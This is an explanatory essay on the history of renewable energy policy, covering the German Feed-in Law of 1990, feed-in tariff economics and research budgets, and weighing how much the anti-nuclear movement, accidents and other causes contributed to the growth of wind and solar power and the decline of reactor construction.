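In February 1975, the same month as the OOA meeting near Bryrup, protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village on the Rhine near Freiburg. Kirchhof (2020) notes in *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* that French and German activists protested there together. The utility never built the plant.

OOA's complaint that these protesters offered no alternative was soon out of date. Hager (2016), in *The Grassroots Origins of the German Energy Transition*, found that activists in the Freiburg area built a network of technical and political innovators that began to make the city a "Solar Region" well before federal policy supported renewables. They did this in a state whose political leaders had close ties to the conventional energy industry. Opponents of the Wyhl reactor also helped to found the Öko-Institut in Freiburg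 in 1977 to provide expertise independent of government and industry. The Fraunhofer Society's solar energy institute, which opened in the city in 1981, grew out of semiconductor research rather than protest.

The Green Party, which drew many of its members from the antinuclear movement, entered the federal parliament in 1983. It soon introduced two electricity bills, which Milder (2022) describes in *A Struggle to Remake the Market*, a history of German energy policy in the 1980s. One would have made utilities connect wind turbines to the grid and pay the turbines' owners 70% of the retail price of electricity. The other, written by researchers at the Öko-Institut, would have taken the grid away from the utilities and put municipalities in charge of the electricity supply. Parliament adopted neither, but Milder argues that they made a modest rise in the price for small producers seem reasonable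 by comparison.

### Hydropower owners and the law of 1990

Anyone who wanted to sell electricity in West Germany needed access to the grid, and a 1935 law let the utilities decide who got it. Each utility had a monopoly in its own territory. Even the coal companies of the Ruhr tried and failed to sell electricity to the grid in the 1950s. In 1979 the utilities agreed to buy surplus power from industrial plants, but only at a price based on the fuel this saved them. An antitrust reform in 1980 also gave other small producers some protection.

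The largest group of small producers owned hydropower plants. Most were family businesses, and many were failing because the utilities paid so little for their electricity. By 1988 about 3,500 of these plants supplied 0.2% of the country's electricity. Their owners had little in common with the Greens. Matthias Engelsberger, the president of their national association, was a conservative member of parliament who owned a small plant in Bavaria. In 1985 he told parliament that anyone who thought renewable energy could replace nuclear power was either a dreamer or "an incorrigible ignoramus".

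The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 strengthened the owners' position. One of their regional leaders, Manfred Lüttke, had been writing to the economics minister, Martin Bangemann, since January. In May he wrote that the public's new demand for renewable energy could be met only if small producers got a fair price. The government still supported nuclear power and did not intend to close reactors, but it wanted to show some interest in alternatives. An official in the ministry urged the utilities to make a concession for this reason, and admitted that "we are only talking about a limited potential". In August the utilities promised to pay small producers 30% more on average.

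Wind power advocates then asked for the same increase. Many of them had come from the antinuclear movement, and some wanted public control of the grid, but wind turbine owners had the same practical problem as watermill owners. Dietrich Koch, a teacher who had installed a turbine outside his home in 1982, wrote to his utility to claim the 30% increase and asked the ministry to intervene.

In parliament, wind power gained two supporters from the governing party, Erich Maaß and Peter Harry Carstensen, who represented the windy northern coast. Maaß expected wind power to bring 15,000 jobs to a poor region. In 1988 they and Engelsberger proposed a resolution calling for better prices, and 70 of their party's backbenchers signed it at once. The party's leaders opposed it. When the three threatened to seek votes from the opposition, the leaders delayed by sending the government 39 written questions.

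The ministry still hoped for a voluntary agreement, but Engelsberger recalled that the utilities' negotiator would not offer even a tenth of a pfennig more. In 1990, shortly before he retired from parliament, Engelsberger won support for a resolution that obliged the government to legislate if the utilities did not raise the prices they paid. They did not, and parliament passed the Feed-in Law on 7 December 1990 with votes from all sides.

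Helmut Kohl's government had promised a smaller role for the state and a larger one for the market, and it had rejected both subsidies and quotas for renewable energy. But this law needed no money from the federal budget, and its supporters could describe it as a way for small businesses to compete with a monopoly. It also seemed too small to matter, since it affected less than 0.2% of German electricity. A Social Democrat called it "the wiggling of a little toe and no more". The utilities' spokesman predicted that it would not produce one additional kilowatt-hour of renewable electricity.

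Antinuclear feeling was therefore essential to the law, but indirectly. It gave the government a reason to offer small producers something and had brought many of the wind pioneers into the field. But the people who got the law through parliament were conservatives with local or personal interests, and at least one of them did not believe renewables could replace nuclear power.

### How a feed-in tariff works

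A feed-in tariff legally requires electricity companies to buy power from small producers at a set price. The 1990 law set the price at 90% of the retail rate for wind and solar power and 75% for small hydropower. Producers no longer had to negotiate, and utilities could pass the cost on to their customers.

Suppose a farmer pays 200,000 marks for a turbine that produces 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year, costs 5,000 marks a year to run and lasts 20 years. The retail price is 28 pfennig per kilowatt-hour, roughly the figure Milder gives for the period. The other numbers are invented, and the example ignores interest.

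| Basis of the price | Price per kilowatt-hour | Yearly income after running costs | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility's saved costs | 10 pfennig | 5,000 marks | 40 |
| Saved costs plus 30% | 13 pfennig | 8,000 marks | 25 |
| 90% of the retail price | 25.2 pfennig | 20,200 marks | 10 |

At either of the lower prices, the turbine wears out before it pays for itself. At 25.2 pfennig, the farmer recovers the cost in about ten years and makes a profit in the next ten. A bank can make the same calculation, so the farmer can also borrow more easily. The utilities' 30% increase helped some existing hydropower plants survive but did not make new wind turbines profitable. Helmut Häuser, an engineer who had left the aerospace industry to promote wind and solar power, made this point in the late 1980s.

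A feed-in tariff pays nothing for research, but it encourages research through the market-size effect.

Häuser estimated that solar power might need as much as 2 marks per kilowatt-hour to cover its costs, about seven times the retail price. A tariff of 90% of the retail price would cover only an eighth of that. He wanted a separate tariff for each technology, high enough to cover its costs. Solar panels were too expensive for most buyers, and low demand kept them expensive. A guaranteed price would bring in buyers, mass production would make panels cheaper, and the tariff could then fall. One of his former colleagues predicted that the price of a small rooftop system would drop from 25,000 marks to between 6,000 and 8,000 within a decade. Häuser calculated that 40,000 new systems a year would add no more than 0.07 pfennig to the price of a kilowatt-hour.

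Germany adopted this approach a decade later. In 2000, a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed the Renewable Energy Sources Act, which set separate prices for each technology and guaranteed them for 20 years. A 2004 amendment raised the solar price enough to cover costs fully.

Germany's onshore wind capacity grew from 72 megawatts in 1990 to 53,193 megawatts in 2020, according to Milder, and passed 6,000 megawatts about ten years after the 1990 law. Solar capacity was only 568 megawatts in 2004 but reached 49,047 megawatts by 2020. Wind power grew quickly under a tariff that roughly covered its costs, and solar power took off only after its tariff did too. This suggests that the tariff level mattered, although solar panels were also becoming cheaper worldwide. A research ministry programme that subsidised 100 megawatts of turbines also contributed to the early growth of wind.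 These figures do not show how much of the growth would have happened without the antinuclear movement.

### What campaigners, firms and governments contributed

The Danish campaign's clearest contribution was to supply members for OVE. Albertsen, Terney and many others came from OOA, and OVE's meetings brought them together with builders such as Grove-Nielsen and Stiesdal. This did not require persuading established engineers to leave reactor research, which is consistent with the patent evidence on newcomers.

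The designs were less original. Tvind's builders got their blade joint from Hütter, and Grove-Nielsen got his brake from Gedser. Their contribution was to combine other people's ideas and share the results cheaply or for free, which helped small workshops that could not afford their own research.

Firms turned these designs into reliable products. In 1981 Vestas substantially rebuilt the turbine it had licensed, giving it a long main shaft on two large bearings and a brake that did not strain the gearbox. It sold thousands of this model and its successors. Nordtank, which had made tank trucks, used its experience with large steel cylinders to build tubular towers. Many of the firms' early sales were in California, where demand for turbines boomed between 1982 and 1986, so Danish buyers alone did not sustain the industry.

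Governments helped more by testing turbines or making them profitable to own than by trying to build them. Denmark's energy ministry became the main investor in a company for large turbines in 1981, but withdrew in 1985 after technical and financial problems. The Risø test station and the 30% grant worked better, partly because builders already had turbines to test and there were already customers who could use the grant.

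Neighbours often bought a turbine together. Individuals and cooperatives still owned most of Denmark's 6,300 turbines in the late 1990s. The campaign had spread the idea that citizens could produce their own electricity, but Danish farmers had run cooperatives for generations and knew how to share the cost of a machine. In Germany, brochures in the 1990s advertised wind turbines as an "ecological investment", and the Feed-in Law made them a safe one. Buyers who opposed nuclear power are difficult to separate from those who simply wanted a good return.

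The campaigns also helped win votes in parliament, though in different ways. In Denmark, OOA stayed out of party politics and won over the public until a majority in parliament rejected nuclear power. In Germany, the Greens had too few seats to pass anything in the 1980s, and the 1990 law depended on conservative support. By 2000 the Greens were in government and could help write the stronger law.

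Timing probably helped Germany as well. Danish activists had begun building turbines when almost none were for sale, and some of theirs fell apart. When the Feed-in Law took effect in 1991, German farmers could buy turbines from manufacturers with a decade of experience, including Enercon, whose founder had started with blades from Økær.

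## How much of the growth of renewables the movement explains

Campaigners in Denmark and Germany helped start a wind industry and pass laws that made wind and solar power profitable. But governments and companies had other reasons to want both technologies, and renewables have also grown in countries where campaigners achieved little. If the movement redirected research from nuclear power to renewables, the shift should be visible in public research budgets.

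### Public research budgets

Nuclear power's share of IEA member governments' spending on energy research fell from 75% in 1974 to 20% in 2022, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer* (2023). Renewables received only 7% in 1990, after many of the largest protests and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Fossil fuel research peaked in the 1980s and early 1990s, so part of the share that nuclear power lost probably went to coal, oil and gas.

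The shares of renewables and energy efficiency each rose from 7% to 22% in the 1990s and 2000s. Efficiency has since reached 24%, but renewables had fallen to 13% by 2022, even though countries were installing far more wind turbines and solar panels than in 2010.

| Field | Share of IEA members' budgets in 2022 | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | 24% | $5.9 billion |
| Nuclear power | 20% | $4.9 billion |
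| Renewables | 13% | $3.2 billion |
| Hydrogen and fuel cells | 13% | $3.2 billion |
| Fossil fuels | 6% | $1.5 billion |
| Everything else, including grids and storage | 24% | $5.9 billion |

The amounts are shares of a $24.6 billion total. Nuclear research still received about 50% more funding than renewables research. Governments worldwide spent about $43.6 billion on energy research in 2022 and $55 billion in 2024.

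The price of oil fits the early history of renewables better than the protests do. If parliaments had responded to the protests by moving money from reactors to wind and solar power, renewables should have gained in the 1970s and 1980s and kept their gains. But according to *Big Promises and Fragile Coalitions*, a study of the early solar cell industry, broad support for selling solar cells ended in the 1980s, when oil was plentiful and conservatives reacted against such programmes.

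The timing does not rule out a slower influence. People who protested in their twenties in 1975 were old enough to run ministries by 1998, when the Greens entered the German government. But other causes also had time to act in those 23 years. Climate change, for example, became a major political issue only around 1990.

### Germany and Japan

*Comparing electricity transitions* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed rival explanation. It compares Germany with Japan from 1970 onwards. Both are rich industrial countries with little oil or gas, and both responded to the oil crises by building reactors and funding research on alternatives. Both also had strong anti-nuclear movements, and Japanese protesters kept more than half of the country's planned reactors from getting a site. Yet in 2010 Japan had the third largest reactor fleet in the world and got less than 2%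 of its electricity from new renewables such as wind and solar power. By then Germany had passed a law to close its reactors and was a leader in renewables. If the anti-nuclear movement were the main cause of Germany's growth in renewables, Japan should have had more similar growth.

Cherp and colleagues start with demand for electricity. Germany and Japan used similar amounts in 1970, but by 2010 Japan used almost 80% more. German demand stagnated in the 1990s, so the country could do without new reactors. Japanese demand kept growing, and Japan had little fuel of its own. Even with nuclear power counted as domestic, it generated only 20–45% of its electricity from domestic sources, compared with 75–90% in Germany, where the main source was coal. Japan built 15 reactors in the 1990s, while Germany built none. Without orders at home, German reactor manufacturers looked for other business.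 Siemens, which had helped to build every German reactor, sold its reactor division in 2001 and went into wind turbines.

Coal also helps explain why Germany voted to phase out nuclear power. The Greens governed from 1998 with the Social Democrats, who had long represented the coal industry. Coal and nuclear plants compete to supply the constant part of electricity demand, and with total demand stagnant and prices falling, there was no room for both to expand. The Social Democrats therefore had their own reason to accept a phase-out, which was what the Greens wanted most. A 2002 law banned new reactors and limited existing ones to an average operating life of 32 years. In return, coal kept most of its subsidies, about €35 billion between 1997 and 2003, and the Greens agreed to higher taxes on natural gas, which competes with coal.

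Germany's wind power boom of the 1990s relied at first on Danish technology, because the German state's research programme had not produced a turbine that would sell. In Japan, utilities voluntarily offered wind producers about 11 US cents per kilowatt-hour, slightly more than the German rate of 9.5 cents, but few turbines went up. The available designs were poorly suited to Japan's turbulent winds, lightning and earthquakes, and one estimate puts Japan's potential for wind power on land at about a sixth of Germany's.

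The German boom created a lobby of turbine owners and manufacturers, who pressed for the stronger renewable energy law of 2000. Jewell, one of the researchers on the comparison, points out that by the early 2000s the wind industry employed more people than nuclear power, although it supplied less than a tenth as much electricity. Japan had no comparable lobby, while about 10,000 companies there did business with the nuclear industry.

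Jewell calls it a myth that a country needs only anti-nuclear feeling and a capable democratic government to switch to renewables. She also points out that Fukushima did not change either country's renewable energy targets. Both governments had adopted ambitious targets in 2010, when they still planned to get more from nuclear power.

The comparison with Japan is good evidence that a strong movement is not enough, but much weaker evidence that the movement was unimportant. Cherp and colleagues left the effects of social movements and public opinion out of their analysis to see how far demand, technology and interest groups could explain the difference, and they say other causes may have contributed. Two countries also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause. For example, German protesters could found a party, win seats with a small share of the vote and join a coalition,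 while equally determined protesters in Japan had no such route to power because one party governed almost without interruption.

### The movement's part in the rival causes

The movement helped bring about several of the causes in this explanation. The Danish turbines that reached Germany came from an industry that opponents of nuclear power had helped to start. The coalition that passed the laws of 2000 and 2002 included a party that had grown out of the protests. Coal interests alone had not produced such laws. In the 1970s, when the Social Democrats' ties to coal were at least as strong, they led governments that promoted reactors.

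Even the German response to Fukushima owed a good deal to earlier politics. In 2010 a conservative government had extended the lives of the reactors by 8 to 14 years. After the accident it went back to the timetable that the Greens had negotiated, which was set out in a 2002 law. Cherp and colleagues note that the seven reactors it shut down immediately all fitted that timetable.

When causes depend on each other like this, it makes little sense to divide the growth between them by percentage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would have built 50 gigawatts of wind and solar power with both a movement and favourable conditions, 10 with only the conditions, 2 with only the movement, and none without either. Removing the movement would have cut the total by 40 gigawatts, and removing the conditions would have cut it by 48. One historian could therefore credit the movement with 80%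 of the growth and another could credit the conditions with 96%, and both would be right.

It is more useful to ask whether the movement made a difference when the outcome was open. In the magazine Options (2017), Jewell accepts that political will has "a window where it can make a difference", though she considers it far from the only factor. Germany probably had such a window around 2000. Nuclear power had lost its momentum, the wind lobby was new and well organised, and the Greens were in government for the first time.

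### How solar power became cheap

The growth of solar power is harder to attribute to the movement than that of wind, because most of the fall in solar prices happened in factories far from the protests. Japan was the first leader. Its government started a solar research programme called Sunshine in 1974 and expanded it in 1980, mainly because it feared for its energy supply. In the 1990s Japanese electronics companies such as Sharp, Sanyo and Kyocera made more solar panels than any other country's manufacturers, and Japan installed six to seven times as much solar capacity as Germany.

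Japan did not take this money from nuclear power. In the 2000s it spent twice as much on nuclear research as all other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined. Cherp and colleagues cite an estimate that Japan had also accumulated more knowledge of solar power than any other country. A government that wants to import less fuel can support both technologies, so it need not cut research on reactors to fund more research on renewables.

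Japan's knowledge of solar technology did not lead it to install many panels, however. The German law of 2000 guaranteed a very high price for solar electricity, and by the middle of the decade Germany had overtaken Japan in installing and manufacturing panels. Japan strengthened its support for solar power after 2012 and had nearly caught up by 2015, with 33 gigawatts installed compared with Germany's 40. The two episodes suggest that laws mattered a great deal once usable panels existed, which supports the movement's claim that it influenced solar power through legislation.

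By then production was moving to China. In April 2024 S&P Global reported that China had over 80% of the world's capacity to manufacture solar modules. Factories worldwide could make more than 1,000 gigawatts a year, while demand was just over 500, and analysts expected the surplus to keep prices low for years. European buyers benefited. The French research institute Ifri (2024) found that Europe added nearly 60 gigawatts in 2023, 40% more than the year before, while its own solar manufacturers were closing down. The European Union had 406 gigawatts of solar capacity by the end of 2025, five times as much as in 2015, according to SolarPower Europe's *Manufacturing*.

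Some research stayed where it was when the factories moved. The cell design that is now becoming standard came from Germany's Fraunhofer Society. In *Renewable futures and industrial legacies*, Nahm found that Chinese, German and American companies developed different strengths in wind and solar power even though their governments had similar aims. No single country's politics can therefore explain why solar panels became cheap.

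Early buyers may still have mattered more than their numbers suggest. Engineers often describe solar prices with a learning curve, in which the price falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. At 20% per doubling, a commonly used rate, ten doublings cut the price by 89%:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

When the world has made 1 gigawatt of solar panels, one more gigawatt brings the next 20% price cut, but after 1,000 gigawatts the next cut takes another 1,000. German customers bought panels when the market was small, so they helped pay for price cuts that later buyers got for free.

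This is the movement's best claim to have influenced renewables worldwide, since the Greens helped write the German law. But the curve does not show what would have happened without German buyers. If they accounted for two doublings, they would have lowered prices at the time by 36%. Other countries might have bought the same panels later, though, in which case German demand only made prices fall sooner. Some of the price fall along the curve may also have come from research rather than sales.

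### Activists, solar companies and tariffs

Companies may also respond to activists directly. Durand and Georgallis (2018), in *Differential Firm Commitment to Industries Supported by Social Movement Organizations*, followed European manufacturers of solar cells from 1990 to 2011. The manufacturers expanded their solar operations more as the organisations campaigning for solar power became more prominent. How strongly a company responded depended on its location, its sensitivity to information about the industry's potential and its past dealings with activists.

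Georgallis, Dowell and Durand (2019) asked in *Shine on me* why some governments supported solar power with feed-in tariffs. In the abstract of an earlier ERIM version, they argue that governments are more likely to back a new industry when its companies resemble one another and when outsiders recognise and support it. This fits Germany in the 1980s and 1990s, when the owners of watermills and wind turbines asked for the same thing and had allies in several parties.

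Both studies suggest that activists can influence a new industry, but neither measures opposition to nuclear power. An organisation can campaign for solar panels without taking a position on reactors. Activists may also have been most prominent where solar companies were already doing well or governments were already sympathetic. In that case, the studies would overstate the activists' influence.

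A strong nuclear industry may even have helped solar companies in one respect. *How can emerging industries secure state support*, an HEC Paris article based on an interview with Durand, quotes a solar professional who thought that France's nuclear industry "served as an enemy" and gave the small solar companies a common purpose. The benefit was greater where the companies were already similar.

### France

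The French state built nuclear reactors despite protests at home, and the country still gets well over half of its electricity from them. France also spends more on energy research, relative to its economy, than any other IEA member. In 2022 it spent $1.31 for every $1,000 of GDP, compared with $0.88 in Norway, the next highest.

France gets a much smaller share of its electricity from wind and solar power than Germany does. Supporters of the movement could attribute this to the French protesters' defeat. The rival explanation is that France, like Japan, lacked cheap fuel of its own and so chose reactors, which left little need for other new power stations. Both explanations fit the French case, so it can't show which is right. It does suggest that an alternative grows more slowly when the technology it might replace already supplies the market.

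### What governments did after nuclear accidents

Protests are difficult to date and measure, so several researchers have studied accidents instead. *Do we need disasters to adopt more environmental policies?* (2020) counts the renewable energy policies in force each year in 34 OECD countries from 1980 to 2015 and looks for increases after Chernobyl in 1986, a smaller accident at Tokaimura in Japan in 1999, and Fukushima in 2011. It allows for income, energy prices, generating capacity and the governing party's politics.

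The researchers found more policies after Tokaimura and Fukushima in most of their estimates, but no robust effect after Chernobyl. They suggest that renewables were too immature in 1986 to be a solution, and that countries such as Sweden had already acted after Three Mile Island.

They also estimated that an accident's effect lasts about seven years. In their model, 14.1% of the gap between the current number of policies and its long-run level closes each year, and 1 divided by 0.141 is about seven. If the effect shrinks by 14.1% a year, about a third of it is still left after seven years. Other versions of the model put the rate as low as 9.7%, which would raise the estimate to about ten years.

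Counting policies is a crude method because a small grant programme counts as much as a national feed-in tariff. Tokaimura also appears to have had a clearer effect than Chernobyl, which is suspicious because Tokaimura rated 4 on the international scale of nuclear accidents and Chernobyl rated 7, the maximum. Because there was no unaffected group for comparison, the estimates may include the effects of whatever else encouraged renewables after 1999, such as growing concern about the climate.

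*Government R&D and green technology spillovers* (Orsatti, 2023) used difference-in-differences to compare government research budgets for energy with those for other fields before and after Chernobyl, in a sample of patents from up to 16 OECD countries. The two had moved together until 1985. From 1986, energy budgets fell by about 33% relative to the others. Orsatti reports the fall as 39.9%, but he measured budgets in logarithms, so his estimate of −0.399 corresponds to about 33%.

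Governments that became wary of reactors spent less on energy research as a whole, rather than simply moving the money to wind and solar power. Orsatti believes that research on all alternatives to fossil fuels suffered, though his data do not show how much of each budget went to green technology.

He also estimated how the cuts affected innovation. When government research spending rises by 10%, green patents receive about 0.7% more citations from later patents, a sign that other inventors are building on them. By the same estimate, a 33% cut would reduce citations by a little under 3%. That is a small loss, but he followed citations only until 1988, and other work he cites found delays of up to ten years between research funding and the resulting publications.

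Chernobyl may not explain all the cuts, because the price of oil also collapsed in 1986. Cheap oil gives governments less reason to fund energy research but doesn't have that effect on health or farming research, so it would produce the same gap between budgets. Orsatti included the oil price in his model, but treated it as affecting all fields equally. Other researchers attribute the cuts to the liberalisation of energy markets. Orsatti replies that energy research budgets in a group of European countries fell by 57% on average between 1985 and 1990, although those countries had not liberalised their markets as Britain and the United States had.

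### Patents after cancelled reactors

Berthélemy (2012), in *What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies?*, studied innovation in the technology the movement opposed. He counted 7,999 patents for conventional reactors in 12 OECD countries between 1974 and 2008. Applications fell from 371 in 1984 to 82 in 2005, then began to recover. He tested whether patents fell when a country abandoned reactors already under construction, which happened 51 times, 41 of them in the United States.

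Patents did fall, by about 4% for each doubling of the cancelled capacity. But the formula uses the logarithm of one plus the cancelled megawatts, which has the odd result that the first 1,000-megawatt cancellation in a year cuts a country's patents by 32%, and a second cuts the remainder by only 4%. The estimated size of the effect is therefore less reliable than its direction.

A 10% rise in public spending on reactor research also increased patents by about 0.7%. Reactor construction increased them too, and construction abroad had roughly twice the effect of construction at home. A campaign that stops construction in one country may therefore leave inventors there with a good reason to continue, as long as other countries are still buying reactors.

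Berthélemy treats the cancellations as political decisions that followed Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But utilities also cancelled reactors because costs had risen or demand was lower than expected, and the same conditions would have discouraged inventors. Even if every cancellation were political, the result would show only that inventors filed fewer reactor patents, not whether they moved to wind turbines, gas turbines or something outside energy.

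### Children under the Chernobyl cloud

One surprising piece of evidence concerns people too young in 1986 to invent anything. In *Inventing Green*, Mehic (2026) compared 284 Swedish municipalities. Rain brought down most of the radioactive material from Chernobyl, so the weather in late April 1986 largely determined which places received it. The affected places were therefore unlikely to have already had more inventors interested in green technology, and patent records from before the accident show no such difference.

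Municipalities with more fallout later produced more green patents, about 12% more for each standard deviation of fallout (roughly how far a typical municipality was from the average). The increase appeared only in the 2000s and became statistically significant in 2007–2011. The total number of patents did not change, so inventors in these places had shifted toward green technology.

To find out who these inventors were, Mehic linked a sample of 1,149 patents to official records on 1,011 people. The effect came from those who were under 20 and living in affected areas in 1986. Their first patent was also more likely to be for a green invention. Older inventors showed no comparable change. The fallout influenced who entered the field, whereas Dugoua and Gerarden found that higher gas prices mostly draw more inventions from people already in clean energy.

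The effect was small for the country as a whole. About 17% of Swedes lived in areas with above-average fallout, where exposure averaged 1.5 standard deviations. Mehic multiplies these figures to estimate the national increase:

0.12 × 1.5 × 0.17 ≈ 3.1%

That is about 250 of the 8,144 green patents filed from 2007 to 2021. The figure is rough because it treats places with average fallout or less as unaffected. It also leaves out any effect the news had on children throughout Sweden, since the method detects only differences between places.

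The accident does not seem to have made these children more hostile to nuclear power as adults or more likely to join environmental organisations, though they were slightly more likely than others to support public investment in green technology. The official classification of green technologies that Mehic used covers those that reduce greenhouse gas emissions, including nuclear reactors, so some of the additional patents could in principle be for better reactors.

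### What can be attributed to the movement

None of the accident studies measures the effect of a campaign. An accident frightens people whom activists have never reached and can change budgets, votes and careers without any organisation, while a campaign works for years between accidents and can offer a specific proposal. Accidents and campaigns also reinforce each other. After Chernobyl, German ministers wanted to show interest in alternatives, and small power producers had a demand ready. Estimates of an accident's effect will therefore include some of the effect of that preparation.

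A better test would compare countries where people heard the same news but the movements differed in strength. It would track research on nuclear, wind and solar power separately for several decades, and control for coal reserves, growth in demand and the voting system. Germany and Japan after 1986 come close, but two countries are too few.

On the available evidence, the movement did little to move public research money from reactors to renewables. Renewables gained their share of that money late, the cuts after Chernobyl affected energy research in general, and Japan led in solar research while spending heavily on reactors. The Danish research centre Risø, which turned from nuclear power to wind, looks like an exception.

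The case for the movement's influence is stronger for the laws and the early markets. Germany would probably have had a weaker solar tariff in 2000 without the Greens, and German farmers would have had fewer good turbines to buy in 1991 without the Danish activists. Renewables would probably still have become cheap without the movement, because Japan wanted secure energy, China built enormous factories and other Danes were already making turbines, but it would have taken longer. None of these studies estimates how many years the movement saved, and a few years could matter a great deal for a technology whose price falls as people buy it.

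## What happens when opponents block construction

Most campaigners against nuclear power tried to stop particular power stations rather than to promote wind or solar power. In the United States they had many opportunities, because a utility needed a construction permit before building a reactor and an operating licence before loading the fuel. Applying for the construction permit usually led to public hearings. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) counts 237 reactors that American utilities had planned since 1953. The utilities cancelled 108 of them, many before construction had begun.

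### How opposition turns into cost

Opponents raise the cost of a reactor mainly by making construction take longer and by persuading regulators to demand changes. The hearings themselves cost little compared with the reactor. At a hearing, opponents might argue, for example, that warm water from the plant will harm a river. The regulator may then ask for another study or a different cooling system. If construction has already started, workers may have to remove finished parts and replace them.

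*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) describes how regulators often added requirements while a plant was under construction, partly because citizens could still protest after it was approved. A delay can therefore lead to further delays, since a plant that takes longer to build has to meet more new rules. Meanwhile, the utility pays interest on a plant that produces no electricity to sell.

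American utilities were especially vulnerable because most were private companies and dealt with several rival authorities, each with its own hearings. In France and Japan, the state financed or oversaw the reactors and licensing was centralised, which gave opponents fewer chances to intervene. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, used a worldwide sample of power plants to test whether the independence of local governments affects construction. He found that the economics of nuclear, coal and hydroelectric plants are sensitive to it. This fits the idea that local opposition matters more where local governments have power, although decentralised countries also differ in other ways.

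### Interest on a plant delayed by five years

Suppose a utility is building a $2 billion reactor entirely with borrowed money at 10% a year, and the interest is added to the debt until the plant opens. (All the figures are invented.) If opponents halt the work for five years, the debt grows by 61%:

1.10^5 ≈ 1.61

The cost of the delay depends on how much the utility has already borrowed.

| Borrowed when work stops | Extra interest at 5% | Extra interest at 10% |
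|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $55 million | $122 million |
| $1 billion | $276 million | $611 million |
| $2 billion | $553 million | $1,221 million |

A delay at the end of construction costs ten times as much as one that comes when the utility has borrowed only $200 million, but opposition that late is less likely to stop the project. A utility that has spent $200 million can still save $1.8 billion by cancelling. One that has spent nearly everything saves almost nothing by cancelling, so it makes sense to finish the plant even if it will never earn back its full cost.

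Seabrook in New Hampshire is an example of late opposition. Regulators issued a construction permit in 1976, and police arrested over 1,400 protesters at the site the next year. The reactor was complete in 1986 but did not begin operating until 1990. At 10% interest, a four-year delay like this increases a debt by 46%.

These figures exaggerate the burden when inflation is high, because inflation also reduces the real value of debt. If prices rise by 7% a year, the 61% increase is only about 15% in real terms.

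### Protest and the other causes of the American decline

The timing suggests that weak demand mattered more than protest at first. American plans for new reactors peaked in the early 1970s, while protests became common only after 1975 and peaked in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that demand for large plants that run constantly had grown by 6–7% a year in the 1960s but weakened sharply after the first oil crisis. By 1979 the industry already had too much capacity, and construction starts worldwide had been falling since 1977.

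High interest rates are another common explanation, and the example above shows why they would hurt an expensive plant. But Csereklyei studied reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found an effect of energy consumption but no significant effect of real interest rates. Many of these countries had state-owned utilities, which could often borrow more easily, so interest rates may still have mattered for private American companies.

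More recent American reactors have run far over budget without mass protests. In 2017 two South Carolina utilities abandoned a pair of unfinished reactors after long delays. The estimated cost of a similar pair in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and work continued only after the federal government promised financial support. Poor construction management probably explains much of the delay and extra cost. In the 1960s and 1970s builders also lacked standard designs, and regulators had deliberately left the rules flexible while the technology was new.

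Regulation is the hardest cause to separate from protest. Makarin and colleagues cite a study that found that licensing, regulatory delays and changes to existing designs contributed significantly to rising costs. Campaigners asked for some of these rules, but regulators also had their own reasons to tighten them, especially after Three Mile Island.

Protest was probably a contributing cause of cancellations, and most effective against projects with other problems. A utility with growing demand had a reason to sit through years of hearings, but one that no longer needed the electricity could cancel. The movement had a poor record against determined utilities. Between 1978 and 1990, 42 new plants started operating in the United States, including the reactors at Seabrook and Diablo Canyon, which had attracted the largest demonstrations.

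Diablo Canyon also shows how opposition can move a project elsewhere. After losing at Bodega Bay, the utility Pacific Gas & Electric feared another defeat at Nipomo Dunes, an equally scenic part of the Californian coast. It promised the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation, not to build there, and in return the club supported a plant at Diablo Canyon. Two reactors there were connected to the grid in 1985 and 1986.

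### Victories and further protest

Piazza and Perretti compared American counties within 100 miles of a planned reactor, using New York Times reports of 341 protests against nuclear power between 1960 and 1995. Each cancelled reactor was associated with 27% more anti-nuclear protest in nearby counties, and each completed reactor with 14% less. Protests about other subjects rose by 2.3% after a reactor was completed, which suggests that some defeated campaigners turned to new causes.

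A victory in Montague, Massachusetts, led activists to campaign against another nuclear plant. In 1974 a farmer, Sam Lovejoy, sabotaged a weather tower at the site of a planned nuclear plant in Montague and turned himself in to the police. The utility postponed the plant the next year. In 1976 Lovejoy and other local activists founded the Clamshell Alliance, which organised the Seabrook protests.

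Protests were rare, so even a large percentage increase means few additional protests. There were 341 in 35 years, and the main analysis covered 2,025 counties, so most counties had none. Utilities may also have cancelled reactors in places where opposition was already growing, in which case the cancellations did not cause all of the later protest. Piazza and Perretti allowed for earlier protests in each county and for national trends, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

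If the result is right, blocking one project can help a campaign grow. But that success gives campaigners a reason to look for another project to block, and the result is not evidence that they turn to building an alternative.

### What happened after Chernobyl

Makarin and colleagues compared the growth in the number of operating reactors in 34 countries before and after the Chernobyl accident. In the 15 democracies, growth fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country per year, depending on the method. In the other countries, it fell by 0.3 at most. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier account of the research, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large reserves of fossil fuel.

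The timing of these figures is a problem because a reactor enters them only when it starts operating, often a decade after the utility ordered it. American utilities had started no new reactors since Three Mile Island, so the American total would have levelled off in the late 1980s even without Chernobyl. Csereklyei avoided this problem by measuring reactors under construction. She still found that Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide, though the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years, and that Three Mile Island had no worldwide effect. Chernobyl therefore probably did slow nuclear power, but by less than Makarin and colleagues estimate.

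Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl, but most other democracies kept theirs running and built few new ones. The average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years more than in other countries. Older reactors have more accidents, and newer designs are safer, so blocking new reactors may have left people living near more dangerous ones. Gans similarly argued that research bans leave the existing version of a harmful technology in use.

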